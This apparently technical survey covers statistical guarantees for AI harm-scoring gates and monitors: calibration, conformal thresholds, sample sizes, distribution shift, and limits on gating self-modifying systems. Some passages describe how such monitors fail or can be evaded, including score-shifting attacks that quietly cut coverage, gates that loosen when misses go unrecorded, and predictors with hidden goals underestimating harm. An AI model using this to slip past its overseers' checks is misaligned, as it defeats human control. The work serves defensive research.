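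At one layer of Qwen3-32B, the probe's AUC in the new setting was 1.000, so every prohibited action scored on the correct side of every permitted one. But its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of prohibited and permitted actions that it classified correctly, was 0.500, the same as if it had given one answer every time. The scores had shifted relative to the threshold without changing their order. When Chen and colleagues used 24 labelled examples from the new setting to choose a new threshold, balanced accuracy on 96 others rose to 0.972. The results for Gemma and Mistral models were similar.

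This was a small test on scenarios closely related to the training ones. When Chen and colleagues held out whole families of scenarios, such as those about consent or identity checks, the best AUC was between 0.756 and 0.875. Changing the threshold can't repair that loss, because the scorer ranks some harmless cases as more harmful than harmful ones. The 96 examples were also too few to show that the scorer misses at most 2% of harmful cases, which takes at least 149 harmful cases at 95% confidence.

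Recalibration has the same limit. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibration Is Not Control* that any strictly increasing correction keeps the cases in the same order, so it offers the same choice of gates. They tested scores for the risk that an agent would fail at household tasks in a text game, not for the risk of harm. Recalibration cut one score's calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions based on the score were no better once they had chosen the thresholds again.

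The overseer could let the agent continue, hand the task to an expert, or quit. Among situations with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the score did not separate the two groups. A calibrated harm score has the same limitation if an operator uses it to decide when to call a human reviewer, because it measures the risk but not whether a reviewer could reduce it.

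### Why calibration needs outside labels

All these repairs used labelled cases. Requests and their scores alone can't prove that a scorer is calibrated, because calibration also depends on which requests are harmful. Two services could receive identical requests and use the same scorer, but have different specifications of harm. Of the requests scoring 0.01, 1% might be harmful under the first specification and 10% under the second. Any calculation that uses only the requests and scores would give the same result for both services, even though the scorer is miscalibrated in the second.

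Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, conjectures more generally that a system without outside labels can't prove that its confidence is calibrated without an assumption about the distribution of cases. Koomullil gives an informal argument much like the one above and says that a rigorous proof would need a careful treatment of exchangeability, which is still missing.

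Some methods adjust confidence without labels. Liu and colleagues tried one that feeds the guard a blank input, measures how strongly it leans towards "safe", and corrects for that. The average ECE fell by 0.2 to 2.9 points for five of the six guards that judge prompts. For the sixth, WildGuard, it rose from 14.4% to 24.1%, and detecting that increase required labelled benchmarks.

### Blocking actions by a cautious estimate of harm

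Another approach derives the probability of harm from explicit theories about how the world works. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a gate that starts with many theories and uses Bayes' rule to weight each by how well it explains the data. The gate refuses an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it too high a probability of harm, because the average of the theories' predictions can be too low if the true theory has little weight.

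For example, three theories might have weights of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and give an action a 0.1%, 1% and 30% chance of causing harm. The weighted average is 1.8%, which would pass a limit of 5%. The gate instead ranks the theories by weight and counts each one as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those above it. With α = 0.01, it keeps all three and blocks the action because the third theory's 30% exceeds the limit. With α = 0.1, it drops the third theory and allows the action.

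With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the plausible theories, for any action. This guarantee assumes that the true theory is on the list, that the weights are exact, and that α is less than δ times the true theory's weight before any data came in. Unlike many statistical guarantees, it doesn't require the data to be independent draws from a fixed distribution.

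The condition on α is strict. If a million theories start with equal weight and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.00000005. The gate then has to account for extremely unlikely theories, and some of them will predict harm from almost anything. Bengio and colleagues saw this in a simulated game where an agent picks among ten options and an explosion ends the episode if the reward is too high. With α near 0, the gate blocked almost every option, and with α near 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as a gate using the plain average.

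Computing exact weights is infeasible for any realistic set of theories, so a neural network would have to approximate them. The guarantee doesn't cover the network's errors, and Bengio and colleagues say that stopping an agent from finding loopholes in the estimate is an open problem. The data about harm also pose a difficulty, because as long as harm is recorded properly, no observation can separate the theory that predicts harm from one that predicts only whether harm gets recorded. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories in the plausible set and treating tampering with the records as harm in itself.

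Even a correct estimate limits the risk of only one action at a time. An agent that takes 25 actions, each with a 10% chance of causing disaster, has a 93% chance of causing at least one.

The later paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses the danger that a trained predictor might underestimate harm in a coordinated way that gets its answers past the gate. The proposed predictor estimates the probability that statements in ordinary language are true. Its training data record most text as "this person claimed X", not as fact, and its training never rewards it for what happens after it gives an answer. The gate compares the predictor's log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds the answer, and blocks the answer if the difference reaches a limit.

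Under the main theorem, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof takes a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small.

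The argument for a small R is that serious harm would need many coordinated underestimates, which random errors rarely produce, and the argument for a small C is that training contains no signal that favours dangerous predictors. Nobody can compute either number in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it, just as hours of unsuccessful attacks don't bound a gate's miss rate.

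One objection is that training might still produce a predictor with hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a predictor would have to keep making the same rare pattern of coordinated errors while keeping its stated reasoning consistent. They accept that this check could miss knowledge the network can't put into words.

A broader limitation is that the theorem defines danger by the probabilities an ideal predictor would assign given the training data, not by what actually happens, so a hazard missing from the data doesn't count. The argument also depends on the assumption that the ideal predictor would be safe behind the gate. The theorem doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or adversarial queries, which are the main threats to a gate like the one in the million-request service.

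Finally, small increases can add up: if a hundred answers each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.05, together they could multiply the odds by 148, raising the probability from one in 10,000 to about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on each answer doesn't imply a limit on the whole deployment, and leave the connection between the two for future work.

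## Coverage and the bound on missed harm

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that set a threshold from labelled examples and guarantee an error rate, even if the scores are badly calibrated. For a harm scorer, the error rate is the miss rate and coverage is one minus that rate, so an operator who promises a 2% miss rate is promising 98% coverage.

### Setting the threshold

The operator picks a limit d on the miss rate and then takes four steps:

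1. Freeze the scorer, collect n harmful cases that played no part in its training, and score them.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Compute k = ⌊d(n + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
4. Use the k-th smallest score as the threshold t, and refuse every case that scores t or more. If k = 0, refuse everything.

With n = 199 and d = 0.02, d(n + 1) is exactly 4, so the threshold is the fourth-lowest score. If no scores are tied, the gate misses three of the 199 held-out cases.

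Now a new harmful case arrives. If it is exchangeable with the held-out ones, all orderings of the 200 cases are equally likely, so the new case is as likely to have the lowest score as the second-lowest or the highest. The gate misses it only if it scores below the fourth-lowest held-out score, which would put it among the lowest four of the 200. The probability of that is 4/200, or 2%. In general:

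P(the gate misses a new harmful case) ≤ k/(n + 1) ≤ d

Ties can only reduce misses, because the gate refuses a case that scores exactly t.

All n held-out cases must be harmful, because a gate that allows everything would meet a 2% limit on errors over all requests. Similarly, *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy, 2026) sets the threshold for when a program should reword a robot's instructions using only the held-out cases in which rewording made the robot do worse.

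### What a bad scorer costs

The proof uses only the order of the scores, so the bound holds for any scorer, even a useless one. Suppose a scorer gives each request a random number between 0 and 1. The fourth-lowest of 199 such numbers is about 0.02, so the gate misses about 2% of harmful requests, which matches the bound. It also refuses about 98% of safe requests, or about 979,000 a day in the million-request service.

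Ray saw this effect in a small test on 60 tool calls by agents. Four sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 scored the calls, and the target was a miss rate of at most 10%:

| Scorer | AUC | Harmful calls missed | Safe calls refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.53 | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.92 | 6.9% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.98 | 6.4% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.998 | 3.8% | 4% |

All four met the target, but the smallest model did so by refusing everything.

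Coarse scores make the gate refuse more safe inputs. In *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026), language models scored emails for phishing and produced only 10 or 11 distinct scores. If the k-th lowest harmful score is 0.2 and thousands of safe emails also score 0.2, the gate has to refuse them all, because no threshold can separate them from the harmful email. *ConformalGuard* limits refusals of legitimate emails instead of misses, so the tradeoff there is more missed phishing. For Claude Sonnet 4, its method cut wrongly flagged emails from 4.0% to 0.8%, but the share of phishing caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

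### The smallest usable sample

The operator needs n ≥ 1/d − 1 harmful cases for k to be at least 1, which means 49 cases for a 2% limit and 999 for a 0.1% limit. With fewer cases, the method can guarantee the limit only with a threshold that refuses everything.

This is why the gates built on all 23 models in Ray's larger experiment refused everything at a 5% target. Ray took 132 texts from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on agents, and split them in half 500 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. Each half had only 17 or 18 attack goals, but d = 0.05 requires at least 19, so even a gate with a perfect scorer would have refused everything.

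At d = 0.10, nine attack goals are enough. But with 17 or 18 held-out attack goals, d(n + 1) is 1.8 or 1.9, which rounds down to 1. The threshold is therefore the lowest score of any held-out attack goal, and nearly half of the permitted misses go unused. This helps explain why Gemma-2-9B refused 78% of the ordinary tasks at this target (confidence interval 66% to 90%). Its miss rate was 1%, lower than the roughly 5% expected without ties, probably because several attack goals shared its lowest scores.

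At d = 0.20, Gemma missed 13.8%, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, too high to confirm that it met the target. Ray tried four targets for each model, 92 combinations in all. In 24, the gate refused everything, and in 26, the upper confidence limit was within the target. In the other 42, the measured miss rate was within the target but its upper confidence limit was not. The texts were instructions without the agent's calls or their context, so these figures don't estimate how a gate would perform on a working agent.

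### The average gate and the gate in hand

The 2% guarantee is an average over all the sets of harmful cases that the operator might have drawn. If many operators each independently drew 199 cases from the same source and set their gates at the fourth-lowest score, the gates would miss 2% of harmful cases on average, but any one gate might miss more or less. If the scores have no ties, the true miss rate of a gate set this way follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, whatever the scorer. With k = 4 and n = 199, 44% of the gates would miss more than 2% of harmful cases, and 5% would miss more than 3.85%.

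Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, distinguish the two guarantees as follows:

- in expectation: the miss rate, averaged over held-out sets, is at most d
- with high probability: for at least a share 1 − δ of held-out sets, the miss rate is at most d

An operator who has to vouch for one particular gate needs the high-probability guarantee. With 199 cases, a 2% limit and 95% confidence, that means using the lowest score as the threshold (k = 1), because the 95% bound would be 2.4% with k = 2. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses the same calculation to limit false alarms. The smallest samples for each guarantee are:

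| Limit on the miss rate | Harmful cases needed, in expectation | Harmful cases needed, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 2% | 49 | 149 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

These sample sizes are minimums, and they put the threshold at the lowest held-out score. A larger sample lets the operator use a higher threshold and refuse fewer safe cases.

### Bounding the miss rate of a fixed gate

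If the threshold is already fixed, the operator can count misses on fresh harmful cases and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound. For m misses in n independent cases, the bound at 95% confidence is the miss rate at which m or fewer misses would have a probability of exactly 5%. With no misses, it simplifies to:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 3,000, the bound is about 0.1%. Some papers use a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end and gives 0.12%. If the 3,000 are ten rewordings each of 300 requests, counting them as 300 is safer and raises the bound to about 1%.

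In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) apply these intervals to the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They sample answers, have a checker label each one, and compute the interval. Their experiments had a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per setting, which covered few answers. None of the sampled answers was harmful, but the upper bounds ranged from 3.8% to 28%. A bound of 28% corresponds to about 11 sampled answers.

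The paper's main contribution is a lower bound that needs no confidence level. An algorithm searches the tree of possible continuations, using the model's internal activations to pick promising branches, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. For a prompt about robbing a bank, these probabilities added up to about one in a million. A lower bound can disprove a claim that harm is impossible, but it can't show that harm is rare. Both bounds also depend on the checker's definition of harm, which in three of the four experiments was a list of three words or phrases.

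Even a large test with no harmful outputs provides little evidence about rare harms. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that produces no harmful output on 520 prompts, the size of the benchmark AdvBench. At 95% confidence, its harm rate is below 0.57%. But this result has a 59% probability if the true rate is 0.1% and a 77% probability if it is 0.05%, so it barely distinguishes the two rates. The same result would be strong evidence against a harm rate of 1%. Kaur concludes that evidence about the rarest harms will have to come from something other than larger benchmarks.

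### Choosing among several gates

An operator who tests twenty gates and keeps the best one needs a bound that holds for all twenty at once, because the best result may be due to chance. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, face this problem with language models that answer only "block" or "allow". These models give no score to put a threshold on, so the researchers vary the models' written instructions.

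The simpler procedure starts with N candidate sets of instructions, written using separate training data, and computes a Clopper–Pearson bound for each, dividing the permitted failure probability by N. With twenty candidates, a 2% limit on the miss rate and 95% confidence overall, a candidate with no misses must be tested on at least 297 harmful cases to pass, compared with 149 if it were the only candidate. Among the candidates that pass, the procedure picks the one that allows the most safe requests.

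The other procedure repeatedly rewrites the instructions in response to earlier certification results. This would normally invalidate the bound, because the instructions would start to fit the held-out cases. Jawad and colleagues prevent this by revealing only coarse information about those cases and stopping when a fixed allowance runs out. In tests on four datasets of attacks and data leaks, the chosen instructions stayed within the miss limit on new cases.

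Often no candidate threshold passes. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) applies the same kind of bound to models that answer a question themselves only if they are confident enough. With a 20% limit on wrong answers, a threshold passed for only three combinations of model and dataset, and with a 10% limit no threshold passed for any combination.

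### Guarantees for subgroups

A gate that misses 1% of harmful requests in English and 21% in a less common language can still meet an overall limit of 2%, if the less common language accounts for 5% of harmful requests. Gao found a similar imbalance in the false alarms of one agent monitor, which had a rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack.

To guarantee the 2% limit for each group, the operator has to set a separate threshold from each group's own harmful cases. With fifty groups, a guarantee in expectation requires at least 2,450 cases. Being 95% confident that all fifty gates meet the limit requires 342 cases per group, or 17,100 in total. Finding that many by random sampling would mean labelling about 17 million requests, or more if some groups are rare.

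### From one action to a whole episode

The probability that a gate misses at least one of an agent's harmful actions is at most the sum of the probabilities of missing each. If an episode has at most H actions, limiting the miss rate to d/H per action limits the probability of an unsafe episode to d. For d = 2% and H = 20, the limit per action is 0.1%, so the operator needs at least 999 examples of harmful actions to set the threshold.

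The sum can overstate the risk, but it is close to the true risk when misses are independent and rare. In a simulation by Ray with 20 steps and a 5% target, 4.9% of episodes were unsafe.

Ray also proves a version that avoids dividing by H. The operator holds out whole episodes and records the lowest score among the harmful actions in each. If an episode's harmful actions scored 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the operator records 0.4, because a gate has to refuse at 0.4 to catch all three. The four steps above apply to the recorded scores, and 49 episodes are enough for a 2% limit. This version requires that whole episodes be exchangeable and that refusing an action not change what the agent tries next (the section on optimisation against the score returns to this).

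Ray's bound applies to the share of all episodes that are unsafe, so a gate that allows everything can meet it if harmful episodes are rare. To promise that the gate misses something in at most 2% of *harmful* episodes, the operator should hold out only harmful ones.

Which score to record depends on what counts as a miss. Schirmer and colleagues study monitors that read a language model's output as it appears and stop it at the first alarm. One alarm is enough for these monitors to catch a harmful output, so the operator would record the highest harm score in each output instead of the lowest. Their thresholds kept missed detections within the limit on solutions to maths problems, where "unsafe" meant wrong, but false alarms were frequent when the limit was low.

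Monitors set to limit false alarms instead typically raised a correct alarm about halfway through a solution. Such an alarm would count as a catch under the guarantee, even though a user would already have read half of the output. The catch rate also depended on the scorer. The monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs on one dataset of harmful conversations, using a scorer trained for that dataset, but less than 80% on another, using the general-purpose Llama Guard.

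Refusals also add up over an episode. Gao calculates that if a monitor has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each safe step, it interrupts 40% of safe episodes with ten steps and 64% of those with twenty.

### When new cases differ from the held-out ones

All these guarantees fail if the harmful cases that arrive after deployment are not like the held-out ones. Gao set thresholds on one set of agent tasks to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 10%. On other tasks from the same benchmark, two monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. If both sets of tasks had come from the same distribution, the first monitor would have had less than a 0.2% chance of a rate that high.

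A threshold set on one dataset can fail to keep errors within the limit on another. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, five models used thresholds set on school science questions to decide which questions about common misconceptions to answer. All five exceeded the 20% limit on wrong answers, by 1 to 31 percentage points.

### Weighting the held-out cases

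If the operator knows how the mix of requests has changed, weighted conformal prediction can correct for it. Each held-out case gets a weight w, equal to how common such cases are now divided by how common they were in the held-out set. The threshold t is then the highest value for which:

(weights of held-out cases scoring below t + weight of the new case) / (all held-out weights + weight of the new case) ≤ d

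If the weights are equal, this is the original rule. As *KMM-CP* (2026) explains, the guarantee goes back to a 2019 theorem by Tibshirani and colleagues. It assumes that the weights are correct, that every kind of request now arriving could also have appeared in the held-out set, and that a given request is as likely to be harmful as before.

Suppose the operator has 200 harmful cases, 180 in English and 20 in another language, and an attack campaign then raises the other language's share of harmful requests to half. The English cases each get a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and the others each get 0.5/0.1 = 5, so the weights add up to 200. For a new request in the other language, the left side is at least 5/205, or 2.4%. This exceeds the 2% limit, so the gate has to refuse every request in that language, whatever its score. The guarantee still holds, but 20 cases are too few for the gate to accept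 any of these requests within the limit.

The operator has to estimate the weights, usually by training a classifier to tell old requests from new ones. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that this failed for three of four harm scorers. The classifier used the scorers' internal representations, which have so many dimensions that it could separate old from new perfectly. It therefore classified every held-out case as unlike the new traffic and gave them all the same minimum weight, so the weights corrected nothing. Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions raised coverage by 33 percentage points for Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma in a test where the prompts changed over time.

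A few cases can also receive most of the weight. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) reports this problem for a detector of network attacks. On one dataset, weighting raised coverage from about 84% to 90%, still short of the 95% target. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, prove bounds on the true risk when the weights are estimated. These bounds depend on the estimation error, so an operator who can't put a limit on that error can't use them as a guarantee.

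### When the scorer changes

Weighting can't help if the requests stay the same but their scores change. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, set thresholds so that a language model's set of plausible answers to a multiple-choice question contained the right one 90% of the time. When they then showed the model a made-up discussion in which other models all agreed on a wrong answer, coverage fell to 74%. The questions were the same, so every weight would be 1.

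Coverage fell most, from 87% to 47%, on questions where the models had been unsure but still within the threshold. An attacker doesn't need to know the right answers to exploit this. Targeting the 10% of questions the models were least confident about cut coverage on those questions by 40 points, but overall coverage only fell from 90% to 86%, which an operator might not notice. These experiments didn't involve harm scores, but a scorer that reads an agent's whole context could be open to the same influence. Ray adds a term to the bound for such attacks, which the section on adversarial robustness covers.

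Routine changes by the operator can also move the scores. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models with different sampling temperatures and levels of quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. A threshold tested only under the settings used to choose it looked substantially more reliable than it was under other settings. Leong found that three reasoning models used as scorers returned no valid scores when limited to 16 output tokens, because they used the tokens for hidden reasoning. Software that replaces an empty reply with a default score would hide this failure.

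### Adjusting the threshold during use

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, drops the assumption of exchangeability and corrects the threshold as results come in. The operator keeps a working limit a, sets the threshold as if a were the target, and updates it after each harmful case:

new a = a + γ(d − m)

Here m is 1 if the gate missed the case and 0 if it caught it, and γ is a small step size. With d = 0.02, a miss lowers the working limit a by 0.98γ and a catch raises it by 0.02γ, so one miss cancels 49 catches. The limit can't drift far in either direction, because the gate refuses everything once a falls below zero and allows everything once a rises above one. The rises and falls must therefore nearly cancel over a long period, so the gate misses about one harmful case in 50, even if an adversary picks the cases.

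The guarantee applies to the long-run average, so the misses may all occur in a single week. It also requires the operator to find out about every harmful case, including those the gate allowed. An operator who reviews only refused requests will record catches but no misses, so the update rule will keep loosening the gate.

Without labels, the operator can at least watch for changes in the scores. Leong's monitor compares the latest 100 scores with an earlier reference set and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ too much. It detected 87% of the shifts in the main test, after about 40 requests on average. But most of the shifted data consisted of harmful prompts and the reference data of harmless ones, which makes a change easy to detect. In a service where one request in 1,000 is harmful, a window of 100 requests usually contains no harmful ones, so such a monitor could easily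 miss a new kind of attack that the gate also misses.

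## Separability and the price of few misses

A conformal threshold can hold any scorer to a 2% miss rate, but the less the scorer's input distinguishes harmful requests from safe ones, the more safe requests the gate has to refuse to reach that rate. If a teacher and a poisoner send a chatbot the same question about a toxin and the scorer reads only the question, both get the same score, so a gate that refuses the poisoner must also refuse the teacher.

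### The best gate for given information

Suppose a scorer can distinguish only four kinds of request:

| Kind | Share of safe requests | Share of harmful requests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% | 60 |
| B | 30% | 4% | 7.5 |
| C | 9% | 25% | 0.36 |
| D | 1% | 70% | 0.014 |

The last column is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a kind is among safe requests than among harmful ones. The best gate allows kinds in order of this ratio, starting with the highest, until it reaches the miss limit. With a 5% limit, it allows A and B and refuses 10% of safe requests. With a 1% limit, it allows only A and refuses 40%, so each percentage point cut from the miss rate adds 7.5 points of refusals. With a 2% limit, it can allow A and a random quarter of B, and it refuses 32.5%.

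Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933) that no rule using the same information does better. Any rival gate with the same miss rate must refuse some requests with ratios above the cut-off and allow others with ratios below it. These two groups contain the same share of the harmful requests, so the group with higher ratios contains more of the safe ones. The rival gate therefore refuses more safe requests.

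The result applies to any score that orders cases as the likelihood ratio does, as Heng and Soh (2025) note in *Know When to Abstain*. The exact probability of harm, given everything the scorer receives, is such a score once its order is reversed. A calibrated score may not order cases this way, because calibration only requires scores to match harm rates on average.

Heng and Soh point out that nobody knows the true ratio in practice, so real scorers only approximate it. A high refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that safe and harmful cases are hard to separate, since the scorer may be poor. But once a scorer matches the ratio, further training can't reduce refusals at the same miss rate, and only new information can.

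### The price in a Gaussian example

Suppose the scores of safe requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful requests follow the same distribution shifted up by Δ, the separation. The likelihood ratio falls steadily as the score rises, so a simple threshold t is optimal. The miss rate is d = Φ(t − Δ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Solving for t gives:

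share of safe requests allowed = Φ(Φ⁻¹(d) + Δ)

| Separation | AUC | Safe allowed at d = 2% | d = 1% | d = 0.1% | d = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 14.6% | 9.2% | 1.8% | 0.0087% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 47.9% | 37.2% | 13.8% | 0.29% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 82.8% | 75.0% | 46.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 97.4% | 95.3% | 81.9% | 22.6% |

With a separation of 1, the million-request service would refuse about 853,000 safe requests a day to stay within its 2% limit on misses. It would need a separation of about 4.4 to refuse only 1% of safe requests, as the gate in the example does.

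Extra information can raise the separation. If a scorer combines k signals that each have a separation of 1 and are independent within both groups, the combined separation is √k, so reaching 4.4 takes about 19 signals. Real signals, such as a user's wording and earlier messages, are partly redundant, so reaching 4.4 would usually take more of them.

An operator can also send uncertain cases to a human reviewer. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) studies rules with this third option and limits both kinds of error among the cases the rule decides. The best such rule uses two cut-offs on the likelihood ratio and leaves the cases between them undecided. This reduces automatic errors but creates work for reviewers. With a separation of 1, a gate that automatically allows at most 1% of harmful requests and refuses at most 1% of safe ones would send reviewers about 897,000 safe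 requests a day.

### A limit for systems that modify themselves

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, applies this tradeoff to an AI system that keeps changing itself, and concludes that no classifier can be a satisfactory gate on the changes. The argument has five premises:

1. At each step n, the system proposes a change to its own parameters. An exact safety test exists but costs too much to run every time, so a cheaper gate decides.
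2. Total risk must be bounded. If dₙ is the gate's miss rate at step n, the sum of all the dₙ must be finite, which leaves some chance that no unsafe change ever gets through.
3. Total benefit must be unbounded. If aₙ is the share of safe changes that the gate allows at step n, the sum of all the aₙ must be infinite, or the system eventually stops changing.
4. Safe and unsafe changes overlap. Any set of feature values that has a positive probability among safe changes also has one among unsafe changes, and very high likelihood ratios are sufficiently rare.
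5. The miss rate falls at least as fast as a power law, so that dₙ ≤ c/nᵖ for some p > 1.

The proof starts from the fact that aₙ equals the likelihood ratio averaged over unsafe changes, counting refused changes as zero. A standard result, Hölder's inequality, then bounds this average:

aₙ ≤ C × dₙ^β, where β = 1 − 1/α

Here α is any number above 1 for which C is finite, and C depends on α and the two distributions but not on the gate. The sum of the aₙ over all steps is at most a constant times the sum of 1/n^(pβ), which is finite if pβ > 1. A large enough α ensures this, so under a power-law schedule bounded risk implies bounded benefit.

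For example, suppose the separation is 1 and the miss rate at step n is 1%/n², so the miss rates add up to 1.6%. With α = 3, β is 2/3 and C is about 2.72, so the shares of safe changes allowed add up to at most 0.45. On average, the gate allows less than half a safe change in total, however long the system runs.

Scrivens also calculates a ceiling on the number of safe changes a gate can accept over N steps when its miss rates add up to a budget B. Spreading the budget evenly is best because the frontier curves downwards, and the ceiling is then N times the share of safe changes accepted at a miss rate of B/N. For B = 1 and a separation of 1, the first row of the Gaussian table gives these shares. Over a hundred steps, the miss rate is 1% per step and the ceiling is 9.2% of 100, or about 9 safe changes. Over a million steps, the miss rate is one in a million per step and the ceiling is 0.0087%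 of a million, or about 87. A gate that proves changes safe and accepts half of them would allow 500,000 over the same million steps.

The ceiling of 87 depends on Scrivens counting every proposal as unsafe when setting the budget and as safe when calculating the benefit. If only 1% of proposals are unsafe and the operator tolerates one expected unsafe acceptance in a million steps, the gate can miss one unsafe change in 10,000, and the ceiling rises to about 3,200. In the small simulated system that Scrivens tested, about 81% of random changes were unsafe, so the correction there would be small.

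Scrivens calls the ceiling universal because it holds for every way of dividing up the risk budget, but the figure of 87 and the slow growth behind it also depend on the distributions being Gaussian. If even 1% of safe changes fell where no unsafe change ever does, a gate could allow 10,000 of them in a million steps without a miss.

### The exception for slowly falling miss rates

The two aims only require the miss rates to have a finite sum, and the fifth premise adds the power law. The sequence 1/(n ln² n), starting at n = 2, has a finite sum but falls more slowly than any power law with p > 1. Raising its terms to a power β below 1 makes the sum infinite, so the inequality no longer limits the total benefit.

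Scrivens acknowledges that the best classifier may then meet both conditions, and in the Gaussian case it does. At small miss rates, aₙ exceeds dₙ by a factor of roughly e^(Δz), where z = √(2 ln(1/dₙ)), and this factor eventually grows faster than any power of ln n. The shares of safe changes allowed therefore have an infinite sum, while the sum of the miss rates is finite.

Scrivens argues that power laws include all the schedules that matter in practice. But an operator who chooses the schedule could just as easily choose this one, so the theorem doesn't show that bounded risk and unbounded benefit are incompatible for classifiers. The ceiling for a fixed number of steps still applies and is the more useful result, because benefit that grows without limit can grow extremely slowly.

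### Whether overlap comes from lost information

The most important premise is that the features of safe and unsafe changes overlap. In Scrivens's model, the gate receives only a short list of features computed from the parameters. The exact safety test is a function of the parameters themselves, so every setting of them is either safe or unsafe. The two sets are therefore disjoint in the full parameter space, and the premise fails there.

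Suppose a system has two parameters, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and is safe when their sum is negative. For a gate that receives only the first parameter, safe and unsafe settings overlap, because any value of that parameter can occur in either. If the gate allows values below t, it misses a fraction Φ(t)² of the unsafe settings and allows a fraction 2Φ(t) − Φ(t)² of the safe ones. At a miss rate of 1%, it allows 19% of safe settings. A gate that receives both parameters can add them and make no mistakes.

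Scrivens defends the premise by saying that if safe and unsafe changes were perfectly separable, a perfect classifier would exist and no gate would be necessary. But that classifier would itself be the gate, and a perfect rule can exist without anyone having found it or being able to run it efficiently.

The other defence is that every small region of feature space contains both safe and unsafe changes. The paper cites an appendix for a geometric argument supporting this claim, but the appendix contains no such argument. The claim is plausible when there are only a few summary features, but not when the features include every parameter, because a small region well inside the safe set contains only safe settings.

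To avoid this limit, Scrivens proposes a gate that allows any change within a proven distance of a known safe setting (the section on smoothness explains how). This gate never allows an unsafe change but does allow some safe ones, which is impossible under the overlap premise. It can do this because it measures distance using all the parameters. A learned classifier given the same parameters could in principle draw the same boundary, so the theorem limits gates that have lost information, whether or not they are learned. Learning from examples has other limits, but showing them requires a different argument.

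### Eighteen classifiers that failed

In a companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens tested classifiers as gates on changes to a neural network with 240 parameters. The network steers a simulated robot around three obstacles, and a change is unsafe if it makes the robot hit one. The 18 classifier configurations included logistic regression, random forests and a deep network that classified all its training examples correctly, but none met the two conditions.

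These failures are weak evidence for the theorem. At least 12 of the 18 configurations received all 240 parameters, so the overlap premise doesn't hold for them. Some also did worse than chance, which the frontier can't explain. One classifier, retrained every 50 steps, allowed an average of 2% of unsafe changes and 1% of safe ones, while a gate that allowed changes at random would have allowed equal shares of both.

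The deep network probably memorised its 1,000 training examples. When given all the parameters, it allowed unsafe changes nearly 80% as often as safe ones in the test. This failure of learning may be serious in practice, but more data or a better method could in principle fix it.

The standard for failure was also strict. A classifier with a fixed threshold and any miss rate above zero fails automatically, even if it misses only one in a billion unsafe changes, because its misses add up without limit. In a test on synthetic data with a separation of 2, the best classifier allowed 86.4% of safe changes and missed 18.5% of unsafe ones, and Scrivens counts it as a failure for this reason. Testing the tradeoff itself would require tightening the thresholds over time and recording how many safe changes still got through.

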